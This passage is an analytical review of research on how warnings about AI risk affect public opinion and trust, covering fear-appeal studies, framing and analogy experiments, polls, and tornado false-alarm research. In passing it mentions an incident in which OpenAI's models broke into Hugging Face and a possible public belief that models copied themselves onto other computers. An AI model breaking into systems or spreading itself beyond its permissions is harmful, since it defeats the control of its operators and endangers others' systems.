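Hou and colleagues included the frightening packet only to check that a single reading could change opinions at all, so they compared its readers' answers before and after, without a control group. Any change could therefore have other causes. People who answer questions, read something alarming and then answer again can guess what the researchers expect. The questions about safety testing also differed between the two surveys, and everyone got them in the same order. If the second set tended to produce gloomier answers, confidence would have appeared to fall even without the packet. Comparing the packet's readers with the other 718 participants,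 who took the same surveys, would have been a better test.

Those 718 people were in the main experiment, which tested the effect of wording. They read neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems, in a humanlike or a plain version. One humanlike passage says that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version says that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, it favoured no difference on only seven of the 13. Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style, but that repeated exposure to humanlike language could still have an effect.

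Risa Palm and two colleagues published a better-controlled test of a warning in *Science Communication* in 2025. In May 2024 they surveyed 3,165 Americans. The control group read only a short definition of AI. The others also read a mock news article of about 400 words that emphasised either the benefits or the risks of AI for jobs, health care, public safety and education. On a seven-point scale, the article about benefits made people's expectations 0.40 points more positive, and the article about risks made them 0.80 points more negative. The article about risks also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the article about benefits did not reduce it.

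The difference between 0.40 and 0.80 may mean that bad news about AI persuades people more than good news, or only that the bad-news article was better written. Palm and colleagues also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read, so impatient people stayed in it. This flaw probably makes the effects look larger. The bad-news article covered risks such as surveillance and medical errors, not extinction. An earlier American experiment used a single sentence warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Of the people who saw it, 55 percent supported developing AI, compared with 58 percent of those who saw no message.

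### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Critics often say that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each group read five news headlines with opening lines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, except for a control group that read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across topics.

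The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms too. In every group of the third experiment, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

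The paper's title is stronger than its results justify. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the distraction theory predicts. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, enough that some results would look significant by chance, so they applied a correction. After the correction, this result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The third, larger experiment showed no such drop. This is fairly good evidence against a large distraction effect, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

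Asking people to rate each danger separately also lets them worry about all of them at once, but a legislature has limited time for AI and can't do the same. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike descriptions of AI, makes a similar point. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but says the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A survey of newspaper readers can't refute a critic's claim that extinction warnings have diverted research money, because that claim is about budgets.

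### Newcomers and experts at a Harvard talk

In most of these experiments, people read for a few minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed an audience before and after an hour of argument. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke about the book at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put counterarguments to him on stage, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

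The surveys asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. The mean answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose more, from about 50 to about 70 percent, but this exaggerates the change because people had to choose one of seven ranges, and a few people switching to the next range can move the median by a whole range. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

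People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Two people are too few to show that experts found the talk unconvincing, and experts had probably already heard most of the arguments.

The newcomers also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares interpret the link between rising estimates and rising confidence as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. But a skilled advocate can make an audience more confident whether or not the argument is sound. A newcomer who has heard one hour on a disputed question has reason to change their estimate, but little reason to be confident in it.

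The audience was also unusual, in that 93 percent agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction signed by AI company heads before Soares spoke. The study had no control group, the speaker was one of the researchers, and people who have just listened to someone for an hour may feel some pressure to agree. The survey's anonymity would have reduced that pressure but not removed it.

Dividing each change by the length of its scale makes these results roughly comparable.

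| What people read or heard | What the researchers measured | Average change | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article on AI's risks (Palm and colleagues) | Expected effects of AI, from 1 to 7 | 0.80 more negative | 13% |
| The same article | Importance of federal regulation, from 1 to 7 | 0.21 higher | 4% |
| Headlines about extinction (Hoes and Gilardi, first and third experiments) | AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, from 1 to 5 | 0.28 and 0.25 higher | 6–7% |
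| Talk on extinction (Kestin and Soares) | Probability of extinction or permanent loss of power, from 0 to 100% | 6.4 points higher | 6% |

These are modest changes for a single message. They could add up if people hear such messages every week, or they could fade by the next morning. The researchers measured opinions in the same session as the message, so their results don't show which is more likely.

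### When fear appeals work

Campaigners often worry that frightening people will make them stop listening. The best-known theory of when this happens comes from the communication researcher Kim Witte, who proposed in 1992 that people who hear a frightening message first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. They ignore the message if the threat seems trivial or remote. If it seems serious, they then judge whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. People who believe both try to control the danger, for instance by getting a vaccine, while the rest try to control their fear by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them.

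In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 articles on fear appeals, with 27,372 participants. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, so the average person who received one was more persuaded than about 61 percent of the people in the comparison groups. Messages that also told people what they could do had roughly twice the effect of those that didn't.

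This supports half of Witte's theory, since people do respond better when they believe they can do something. But fear appeals that offered no remedy still had a small positive effect, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. The common claim that fear "paralyses" people is therefore too strong, at least as a description of the average effect.

Applying these results to AI takes some care because much of this research concerns personal health, where people can protect themselves by giving up smoking or using sunscreen. Individuals can't protect themselves from a careless AI company in the same way. Their options are mostly political, such as writing to a representative, and work only if many others do the same. Fear appeals were also more effective when they recommended something people had to do only once, so they may be better at getting people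 to sign a petition than at keeping them involved for years.

In this research, "effective" means only that a message moved people in the direction its sender intended. A fear appeal about an imaginary danger would count as effective if it persuaded people, so anyone who cites this evidence to defend a fear appeal still has to show that the danger is real.

In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna describes a master's project at Oxford that tested fear and hope in messages about AI. The 1,200 American participants either read one of three articles or were in a control group. All three articles explained that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One dealt only with the risks, another emphasised promising work on reducing them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

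The fearful article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Nine percent of its readers gave extinction risk the highest possible rating, compared with 2 percent of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. But readers found it less credible than the hopeful article, which partly offset the effect of the fear.

The results on regulation were different. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, apparently because they were more likely to think regulation would work. This fits Witte's theory, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant. An automatic summary posted under the study omitted this caveat and said that a hopeful appeal "creates greater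 support for AI regulation".

Johanna acknowledges the study's weaknesses, including that it tested too many things without firm hypotheses. As a commenter pointed out, it also used only one article for each emotion, so any other difference between the articles could explain the results. For example, the hopeful article described efforts to reduce the risk, which might have made regulation seem more workable even if its tone had been gloomy. A speaker who wants support for a particular law should probably explain why it would work, whether or not the explanation makes anyone hopeful.

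*How scientific consensus messaging promotes public support* (2026) provides some further evidence that it matters whether people think a group can act effectively. In two experiments, telling people that scientists agreed about AI made them more hopeful and their beliefs more favourable, which increased support for AI research. The effect on support through hope was stronger among people who thought scientists could work together well. These messages promoted AI research instead of warning about it, so they are only indirect evidence about warnings.

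### Messages about jobs, children and extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should mostly stop talking to the public about extinction. They accept that the danger is real, but think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about something so far from their own experience.

To test this, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children. Extinction came last overall and ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

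This method is good at ranking messages because people can't call all of them compelling, but one has to come last even if they all work. The study had no control group and didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed or whether anyone signed a petition. People in its focus groups cared a great deal about jobs, but they seldom connected the threat to their own job with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. They might therefore find the winning theme compelling but respond by retraining rather than protesting.

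Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say on a theme. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been around zero. A clumsy message about extinction could have lowered that theme's average in the same way.

The argument about avoiding death fits poorly with the other experiments. If reminders of death made most people reject a message, reading about extinction should have left them no more worried, but it made them more worried in the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi and by Johanna. Jacob Coxon's posts, which reached an enormous audience ten months later, also weakened the claim that extinction can't hold the public's attention. Trippenbach and colleagues may still be right that jobs and children would bring more people to a campaign, since people can pay attention to a warning without acting on it.

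Their advice could lead to fearmongering, a risk they don't discuss. They recommend vivid stories of present harm, such as a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, "regardless of how common they may be". Telling such a story without saying how often these things happen, or admitting that nobody knows, relies on the audience to overestimate the danger.

### Crime as a virus or a beast

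Most of the evidence that a comparison can change minds comes from subjects other than AI. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky asked people how an imaginary city should respond to rising crime. Everyone read the same statistics, but some read a version that described crime as a beast preying on the city, and others read one that described it as a virus infecting the city. Nearly three-quarters of those who read about a beast proposed more policing or punishment, compared with a little over half of those who read about a virus. The second group more often suggested social reforms, such as reducing poverty. When asked what had influenced their answer, most people cited the statistics and hardly anyone mentioned the metaphor.

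Gerard Steen and colleagues tried to confirm the finding in 2014 with four experiments. They added a version of the text with no metaphor, and in two of the experiments they asked for people's opinions before showing them any text. The metaphor had no effect. Reading about crime made people more favourable to policing and punishment whichever version they saw. Similarly, the substance of a text about AI seems to matter more than humanlike wording.

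Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first experiments, and that the answers participants could choose from no longer divided neatly into enforcement and reform. They found the effect again after updating the answers. Their explanation is plausible, but if a metaphor's effect depends on the year and the list of answers, it would be rash to predict how a similar metaphor will affect opinions about AI.

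A review by Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), including Thibodeau, concludes that linguistic framing is powerful but its effects are not inevitable, because people can always reframe an issue for themselves. Other writers are less cautious about the original crime experiments. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), for example, cites them as evidence that metaphors can change behaviour without people noticing, and doesn't mention the failed replication.

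Even if the original finding is right, it doesn't show that comparing AI to a virus would make people want tighter controls. Calling crime a virus made people more interested in treating its causes and less interested in locking anyone up. People who compare AI companies to virus laboratories usually want the opposite response, containment, but the word "virus" can suggest either one.

### Presidents who cite history

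One foreign policy experiment presented a comparison as a reason for a policy, which is closer to how people use comparisons in arguments about AI. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) gave 4,444 Americans imaginary crises set in 2030. In one, China invades Taiwan and the US president orders a strong military response. Some people read only that, while others also read that the president justified the decision by recalling the Munich Agreement of 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia and he later took more.

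In three studies covering several crises, an analogy increased the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. On the original five-point scale, the increase was 0.2 points, or 5 percent of the scale's range, which is close to the effect of a set of extinction headlines.

Two of the analogies had no clear effect. In a crisis with Iran, the president recalled the Vietnam War or the Philippine–American War to explain why overthrowing the government would be a mistake, then ordered a limited strike on nuclear sites. Neither war gave a reason to order the strike. Blair and colleagues suggest that an analogy works better when it directly supports what the speaker proposes. People who mention a laboratory leak and then ask for a law on AI incident reporting may have the same problem, unless they explain how reporting would have helped in the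 laboratory.

In most of these comparisons, the president in the control version gave no reason, so the 7.4 points could be the effect of giving any reason. The third study tested this by telling some people that the president had relied on intuition and others that experts at the Defense and State Departments had recommended the decision. The analogy worked better than intuition but not detectably better than expert advice. If that is also true of AI, a speaker who says "independent testers recommend this" might persuade as many people as one who talks about escaped viruses, and would remind fewer of them of Wuhan.

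The analogies improved people's opinion of the president more than their opinion of the policy. The share who credited the president with qualities such as intelligence and competence rose by 14.2 points, and the share who expected the policy to succeed rose by 7.8. That is a little worrying, since people can mention Munich while knowing very little about it. Blair and colleagues didn't compare good analogies with bad ones, so their results can't show whether listeners would notice a bad one. They warn that leaders could use analogies to win support for unwise policies.

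It is also unclear how far the results apply outside foreign policy. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that most earlier evidence showed weak effects or none. They think analogies may be especially persuasive in a foreign crisis because the public knows little about it at the start. The same could be true of AI, since most people can't check what a speaker tells them about a model's behaviour, but nobody has shown this.

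### The comparisons people already make

Audiences already have their own comparisons for AI before a speaker offers one. Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng and colleagues asked more than 12,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ...". They used software to group the answers by meaning, then refined the groups by hand until they had 20 common metaphors.

The most common answers were a tool and a brain, with about 10 percent each, followed by a search engine with 9 percent and assistants and robots with 8 percent each. About 4 percent of people chose a genie or a similar magical being, so the security writers who likened the Hugging Face models to a genie were using an idea that part of the public already had. Some rarer answers suggested danger. One person compared AI to a tame wolf, and 57 called it a thief.

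None of the 20 groups was about viruses, weapons or laboratories. The nearest was a group of living things that might grow beyond human control, with about 2 percent of the answers, and its examples were mostly plants. For most people, then, the comparison with pathogen research was probably not something they would have come up with themselves. (All the answers date from before the Hugging Face breach, which may have changed this.)

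People who compared AI to a god or a brain trusted it more than others, and people who called it a thief trusted it less. This doesn't show that the metaphor caused the attitude, since an illustrator who has lost work to an image generator may distrust AI first and call it a thief afterwards. People's metaphors also became warmer and more humanlike over the period, although prominent scientists and company heads were warning of extinction for much of that time.

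Specialists also have their own comparisons for AI. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 people who worked in AI and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They found that people disagreed about whether AI was a passive tool or something like a mind, and about whether to speed up or slow down its development. They also noted that it is hard to promote a nuanced position once people have settled on a way of seeing AI. Someone who thinks of AI as a calculator will find the idea of it escaping from a laboratory absurd, so a speaker may first have to explain why the calculator is a poor comparison.

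### An experiment on the pathogen comparison

None of these experiments tested the comparison between AI development and pathogen research, so anyone who claims that it works, or that it causes panic, is guessing. Hou and colleagues came closest, with a packet that mentioned nuclear weapons, but they didn't compare versions with and without the mention, so its effect is unknown.

A good test would give everyone the same short account of a real incident, such as the breach at Hugging Face, and the same proposal, such as a law requiring companies to report accidents. One group would read nothing more. A second would also read a plain reason for the law, a third a comparison with virus laboratories, and a fourth a comparison with airlines, which also have to report accidents. A fifth would read the laboratory comparison and its main limits. Each group would need several differently written versions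 of its text, so that the result wouldn't depend on one unusually good or bad paragraph.

The researchers should ask which policies people support, as well as how worried they are. If the text gives reasons only for reporting accidents, but readers of the laboratory comparison also become more supportive of banning AI research, the comparison has persuaded them of something the text didn't argue for. A few factual questions could reveal misunderstandings, such as a belief that the models had copied themselves onto other computers and were still spreading. The researchers should also ask where people think Covid came from, because someone who blames a laboratory may react quite differently from someone who blames a market. They could ask this a week before people read the text, so that the question doesn't remind them of Wuhan as they read. A second survey a month later would show whether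 any effects last.

Such a study would have to be large. If about half of people support the law without any comparison, researchers would need about 720 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 7.4 points, the average effect of an analogy in the foreign policy studies. But that was mostly the effect of an analogy compared with no reason at all. It would be more useful to test whether the laboratory comparison persuades people more than a plain reason does, and that difference is likely to be smaller. Detecting a difference of 3 points would take about 4,400 people per group, or 22,000 for all five, twice as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three experiments together. With less money, researchers could drop the airline group and the group with no reason, and test the other three on about 13,000 people.

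## What warnings do to public trust

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September 2026, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73 percent were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. At least 47 percent must therefore have held both views. Several of those leaders had given such warnings themselves, so many Americans seem to take the danger seriously while distrusting the people who describe it. These views are compatible, just as someone who distrusts a tobacco executive on everything else may well believe his admission that cigarettes kill.

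Experiments on messages about AI mostly measured opinions minutes after people read them. Polls cover years, so they are the main evidence on whether repeated warnings have reduced the public's trust in anyone.

### Trust in what, and in whom

"Trust in AI" can mean trust in a chatbot's answers, in the companies that build it, in the government that might regulate it, or in the people who give warnings. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked about the answers (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked about companies and the government for *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report. NBC News (2026) asked voters about the political parties, and Anthropic (2026) had YouGov ask almost 52,000 people whom they trusted to make decisions about AI.

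| Trust in | What the pollster asked | Sample and date | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | How much of the time people can trust information generated by AI | 1,397 adults, 19–23 March 2026 | 21% most or almost all of the time; 76% some of the time or hardly ever | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AI companies | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 5,119 adults, 17–23 February 2026 | 8% a great deal or quite a bit; 59% not too much or none | Gottfried and colleagues |
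| Company leaders | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | US adults, published 30 September 2026 | 24% a lot or some; 74% not so much or none | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Government | Confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | The same 5,119 adults | 5% a great deal or quite a bit; 67% not too much or none | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Parties | Which party would do a better job of dealing with AI | 1,000 registered voters, 27 February–3 March 2026 | 20% Republican, 19% Democratic, 24% about the same, 33% neither | NBC News |
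| Decision-makers | Whom people trust to decide how AI is developed and used | 51,993 people aged 16 and over, 1 November–11 December 2025 | 43% independent experts, 20% federal government, 15% AI companies | Anthropic |

These kinds of trust can change separately. Between April 2025 and March 2026, trust in AI's answers hardly changed, but the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent. The share who used it to research things they were curious about also rose, from 37 to 51 percent. People can decide that AI is bad for them without thinking it has become less accurate, and they can keep using it. Low trust in a chatbot's answers is probably a reaction to its mistakes, so it is poor evidence that warnings have frightened people.

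Confidence in AI companies didn't fall either. The share with little or none was 59 percent in both August 2024 and February 2026. But the parties, which had barely differed in 2024, had split by 2026, when 65 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans lacked confidence in the companies.

Views of the government changed more. The share of Democrats who lacked confidence in its ability to regulate AI rose by 20 points, to 74 percent, while the share of Republicans who did fell from 70 to 61 percent. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two surveys, which explains the pattern much better than anything people had heard about AI.

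Polls reveal least about public trust in the people who give warnings. Anthropic's figure for independent experts comes closest, but experts who work for AI companies, such as Evan Hubinger, are not independent, and some independent experts think the danger is overblown. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a September 2026 Politico poll in which most Americans believed AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. People may believe a warning because it fits what they already suspected, so the poll does not measure trust in the person who gave it.

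A fair warning about a careless company ought to make people trust it less, so lower trust isn't always a harm. The complaint against fearmongering has to be that it lowers trust more than the facts justify, and none of these polls can measure that.

### Three explanations of the distrust

In March 2026 David Sacks complained that AI executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* reported that he was referring to a series of recent remarks, mostly about upheaval at work and in society. Dario Amodei had warned that AI could eliminate huge numbers of white-collar jobs. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, had predicted that it would reduce the economic and political power of highly educated voters.

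Axios supported the point with the NBC News poll, describing AI as even less popular than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Whether that is true depends on the measure. Fewer voters viewed AI positively than ICE (26 percent compared with 38 percent), but fewer also viewed it negatively (46 percent compared with 56 percent), because far more were neutral about AI. NBC News had no earlier figures for AI, so its poll can't show that the executives' remarks had made AI less popular.

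Better evidence for Sacks's explanation is that the public's main fear matches what the executives were predicting. In Anthropic's survey, job loss was the most common worry in every state, held by 64 percent of people overall. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 percent in the year before Quinnipiac's March poll. Near the start of that period, Amodei had made a widely reported prediction about entry-level office jobs. But people can also foresee job losses without hearing about them from executives. A Minnesota truck driver interviewed for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) said he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock.

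Amodei rejected the charge in August. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), he agreed that the public has a negative view of AI but called the cause "fundamentally a crisis of trust". By his account, people have suspected for decades that companies, governments and the technology industry are out to cheat them, and AI is the latest example. He added that the industry had not yet delivered its promised benefits, and that "actually curing cancer" would work but an upbeat marketing campaign would not.

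The distrust is general. According to Gallup (2026), only 20 percent of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies in June 2026, compared with 17 percent for big business and 9 percent for Congress. The distrust is also old. In the NBC News poll, 59 percent of voters agreed that the country's economic and political systems were "stacked against people like me". The share was 34 percent in 2002, but it was also 59 percent in April 1992, when few people had used the internet. Long-standing suspicion can explain why people gave AI companies so little credit from the start, but not why opinion of AI became so much worse between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

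Amodei's point about undelivered benefits is harder to assess. Curing diseases was the most popular hope for AI in Anthropic's survey, and 48 percent of people put it in their top three. Yet Gottfried and colleagues found that 30 percent of adults already thought chatbots made them more productive, while only 5 percent thought the opposite. In the same study, 40 percent expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years and 16 percent expected it to be good. More small gains in productivity will probably not win over those who expect AI to be bad, but a cure for cancer might. Amodei also has an obvious interest in an explanation that doesn't blame his own warnings.

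The third explanation is that talking about safety makes people think of danger, whatever the speaker intends. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, Fortune, 2026) cites the historian Richard Popp's research on airline advertising. By the 1930s, airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because these might remind passengers of crashes. Pan Am broke with this practice in the 1980s by advertising its security during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. According to one security expert, the industry then stopped using the word "safe" for good.

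Gioino thinks Anthropic is repeating Pan Am's mistake. One of Anthropic's television advertisements showed a burning house, a crowd being scanned by facial recognition and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether AI could be trusted. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he thought it was satire. Gioino argues that engineers and corporate customers may see such candour as diligence, but that other people remember the tombstones.

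That is a believable account of one advertisement, but the history doesn't fit warnings well. Pan Am's campaign told passengers that they were safe, and the bombing made that reassurance look false. A company that says its product may be dangerous takes the opposite risk. Airlines could also leave danger out of their advertisements because passengers had other grounds for confidence, including government inspectors and public investigations of crashes. An AI company that kept quiet without offering such grounds would be asking for trust without giving people a reason for it. And most people don't need Anthropic to suggest to them that AI could be dangerous. When Gottfried and colleagues asked what kind of AI first came to mind, robots and science fiction were the second most common answer, after chatbots.

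### When opinion changed

If warnings were the main cause of distrust, opinion should worsen when warnings become more prominent. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) has the longest series of comparable answers, most recently from 3,488 adults surveyed on 22–28 June 2026. It records whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports whether people think AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both.

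| Opinion | Earlier | Later | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 38%, December 2022 | 52%, summer 2023 | ChatGPT became popular; AI leaders signed the pause letter and the statement on extinction |
| The same | 52%, summer 2023 | 50%, June 2025 | Warnings about extinction and jobs continued |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40%, 2023 | 31%, 2025 | The same |
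| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 | Executives predicted large job losses; more people used AI |
| The same (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face; Jacob Coxon resigned; company heads called for slower development |

The biggest jump, of 14 points, came in the months when the best-known warnings appeared. In those same months, millions of people first used a chatbot, teachers first worried about AI-written essays, and newspapers began to cover AI every day. The polls can't separate these causes. The warnings continued for the next two years, while concern stayed level in Pew's surveys and opinion improved in Gallup's, which is difficult to explain if warnings steadily reduce the public's goodwill.

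Quinnipiac's figure was about the same after the most intense burst of warnings, in September 2026. This is some evidence against a large effect, but the question was about daily life, and a person can fear extinction and still expect AI to be useful for homework. An effect would be more likely to appear in answers to Quinnipiac's question about human survival, but the pollster gave no earlier figure for it.

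Comparing polls from different pollsters is riskier still. In February, 63 percent of the people Gottfried and colleagues surveyed thought AI was advancing too quickly. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported by Ortutay and Sanders, 64 percent thought it was developing too fast. Despite the similar figures, we can't tell from these polls whether concern rose or fell after the events of the summer. In February, 16 percent chose "not sure", while in October the other three answers accounted for almost everyone. Excluding the unsure respondents would raise the February figure to 75 percent.

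Differences between age groups provide a better clue. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42 to 55 percent, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59 to 47 percent. Both groups lived through the same national warnings. It seems more likely that young people were worried about finding work than that they saw more of the warnings online, since the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent in two years.

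None of this can establish a cause, because pollsters interview people after many influences have already reached them, and have no comparison group that missed the warnings. A survey that happened to be in progress on 8 September 2026, when Coxon posted his thread, would provide better evidence. Researchers could compare people interviewed in the two days before the thread with similar people interviewed in the two days after, when little else had changed. They could also survey the same people repeatedly and ask which warnings they had heard, though people who follow such news may differ in other ways from those who don't.

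### Whether false alarms cost trust

Justified warnings of unlikely events usually turn out to be false alarms, so even careful speakers may lose the public's trust over time. The best research on this is about tornadoes. The US National Weather Service issues many tornado warnings, and for years about three-quarters of them were false alarms.

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They calculated each area's false-alarm ratio, which is the share of its warnings that no tornado followed, and compared it with the number of casualties when a tornado did arrive. Other things being equal, an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio went with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 percent more expected injuries. The study can't confirm the obvious explanation,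 that people who had heard too many false alarms stayed where they were, because it had records only of casualties and not of what people believed or did.

In *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015), Joseph Ripberger and colleagues reported on a large regional survey about tornado warnings. People who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted the agency less were less likely to say they would take shelter. Their opinion of the system's accuracy depended partly on the errors in their own area, which included missed tornadoes as well as false alarms. The AI equivalent of a missed tornado is a company's assurance that a system is under control, followed by a breach like the one at Hugging Face, so false reassurance could also reduce trust.

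*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, by Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015), found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action, as Simmons and Sutter's results would suggest. But a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict what its residents thought the ratio was. Residents also disagreed about what a false alarm is. If a tornado touches down ten miles away, one person will say the warning was right and another will say it was a false alarm. False alarms may change people's habits even if nobody keeps track of them, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some way that the researchers did not measure.

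An experiment can rule out differences of that kind. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had volunteers decide, night after night, whether to pay to salt a town's roads. The volunteers saw a temperature forecast and a computer program's advice, and lost a large sum if they left the roads unsalted and the temperature fell below freezing. Those whose program gave many false alarms trusted it less, followed its advice less often and made worse decisions. The effect was modest, though, and a slightly lower rate of false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast helped more, and volunteers who saw it followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

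Together, these studies make it likely that frequent false alarms reduce trust somewhat. How much of this applies to AI depends on the warning. If a county gets four tornado warnings a year, its residents hear 20 in five years, of which about 15 are false alarms. All come from one agency, and residents learn within an hour or so whether each was right. A forecast that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within ten years is settled only once, a decade later. By then people will have heard contradictory forecasts from hundreds of other speakers, so they have no false-alarm ratio to learn. They may lose patience anyway, but we can't predict when from the tornado studies.

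Responding to a warning about AI could also be more expensive. Sheltering from a tornado takes half an hour, whereas slowing down AI could cost an industry billions of dollars, and people may resent an expensive false alarm more. Hurricanes are a somewhat closer comparison, because they are rarer and evacuating is expensive. *Crying Wolf* (Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, 1998) studied residents of the Carolinas who had been through two hurricane evacuations in one summer, and found that an unnecessary evacuation had little influence on most people's next decision about whether to leave. That is mildly reassuring, though hurricanes are familiar and everyone in the region knows they are real.

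The weather research applies best to AI warnings that come often and have a near deadline, such as claims that a new model is too dangerous to release or that AI will disrupt the next election. If speakers make such claims every few months and nothing happens, listeners can learn to ignore them, and may then ignore a well-supported warning from somebody else. Nobody has measured whether one speaker's false alarms damage another's credibility. LeClerc and Joslyn's result on probabilities probably applies to AI warnings too, since it depends on how people use a forecast and not on how often storms come.

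### Warnings and violence

In April 2026 the debate turned to whether warnings about AI could get someone killed. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’* (Angelo, 2026) described two attacks. A 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Separately, somebody shot at the house of an Indiana city councilman who had supported a data centre in his district. The councilman said the attacker fired 13 bullets into the house and left a sign reading "no data centers".

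Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that some of the public conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences" when people spread them. Lehane, whose company would gain from a calmer public, criticised both "doomers" and people who promise everyone a life of leisure at the beach. He wanted the industry to explain better how AI would benefit families.

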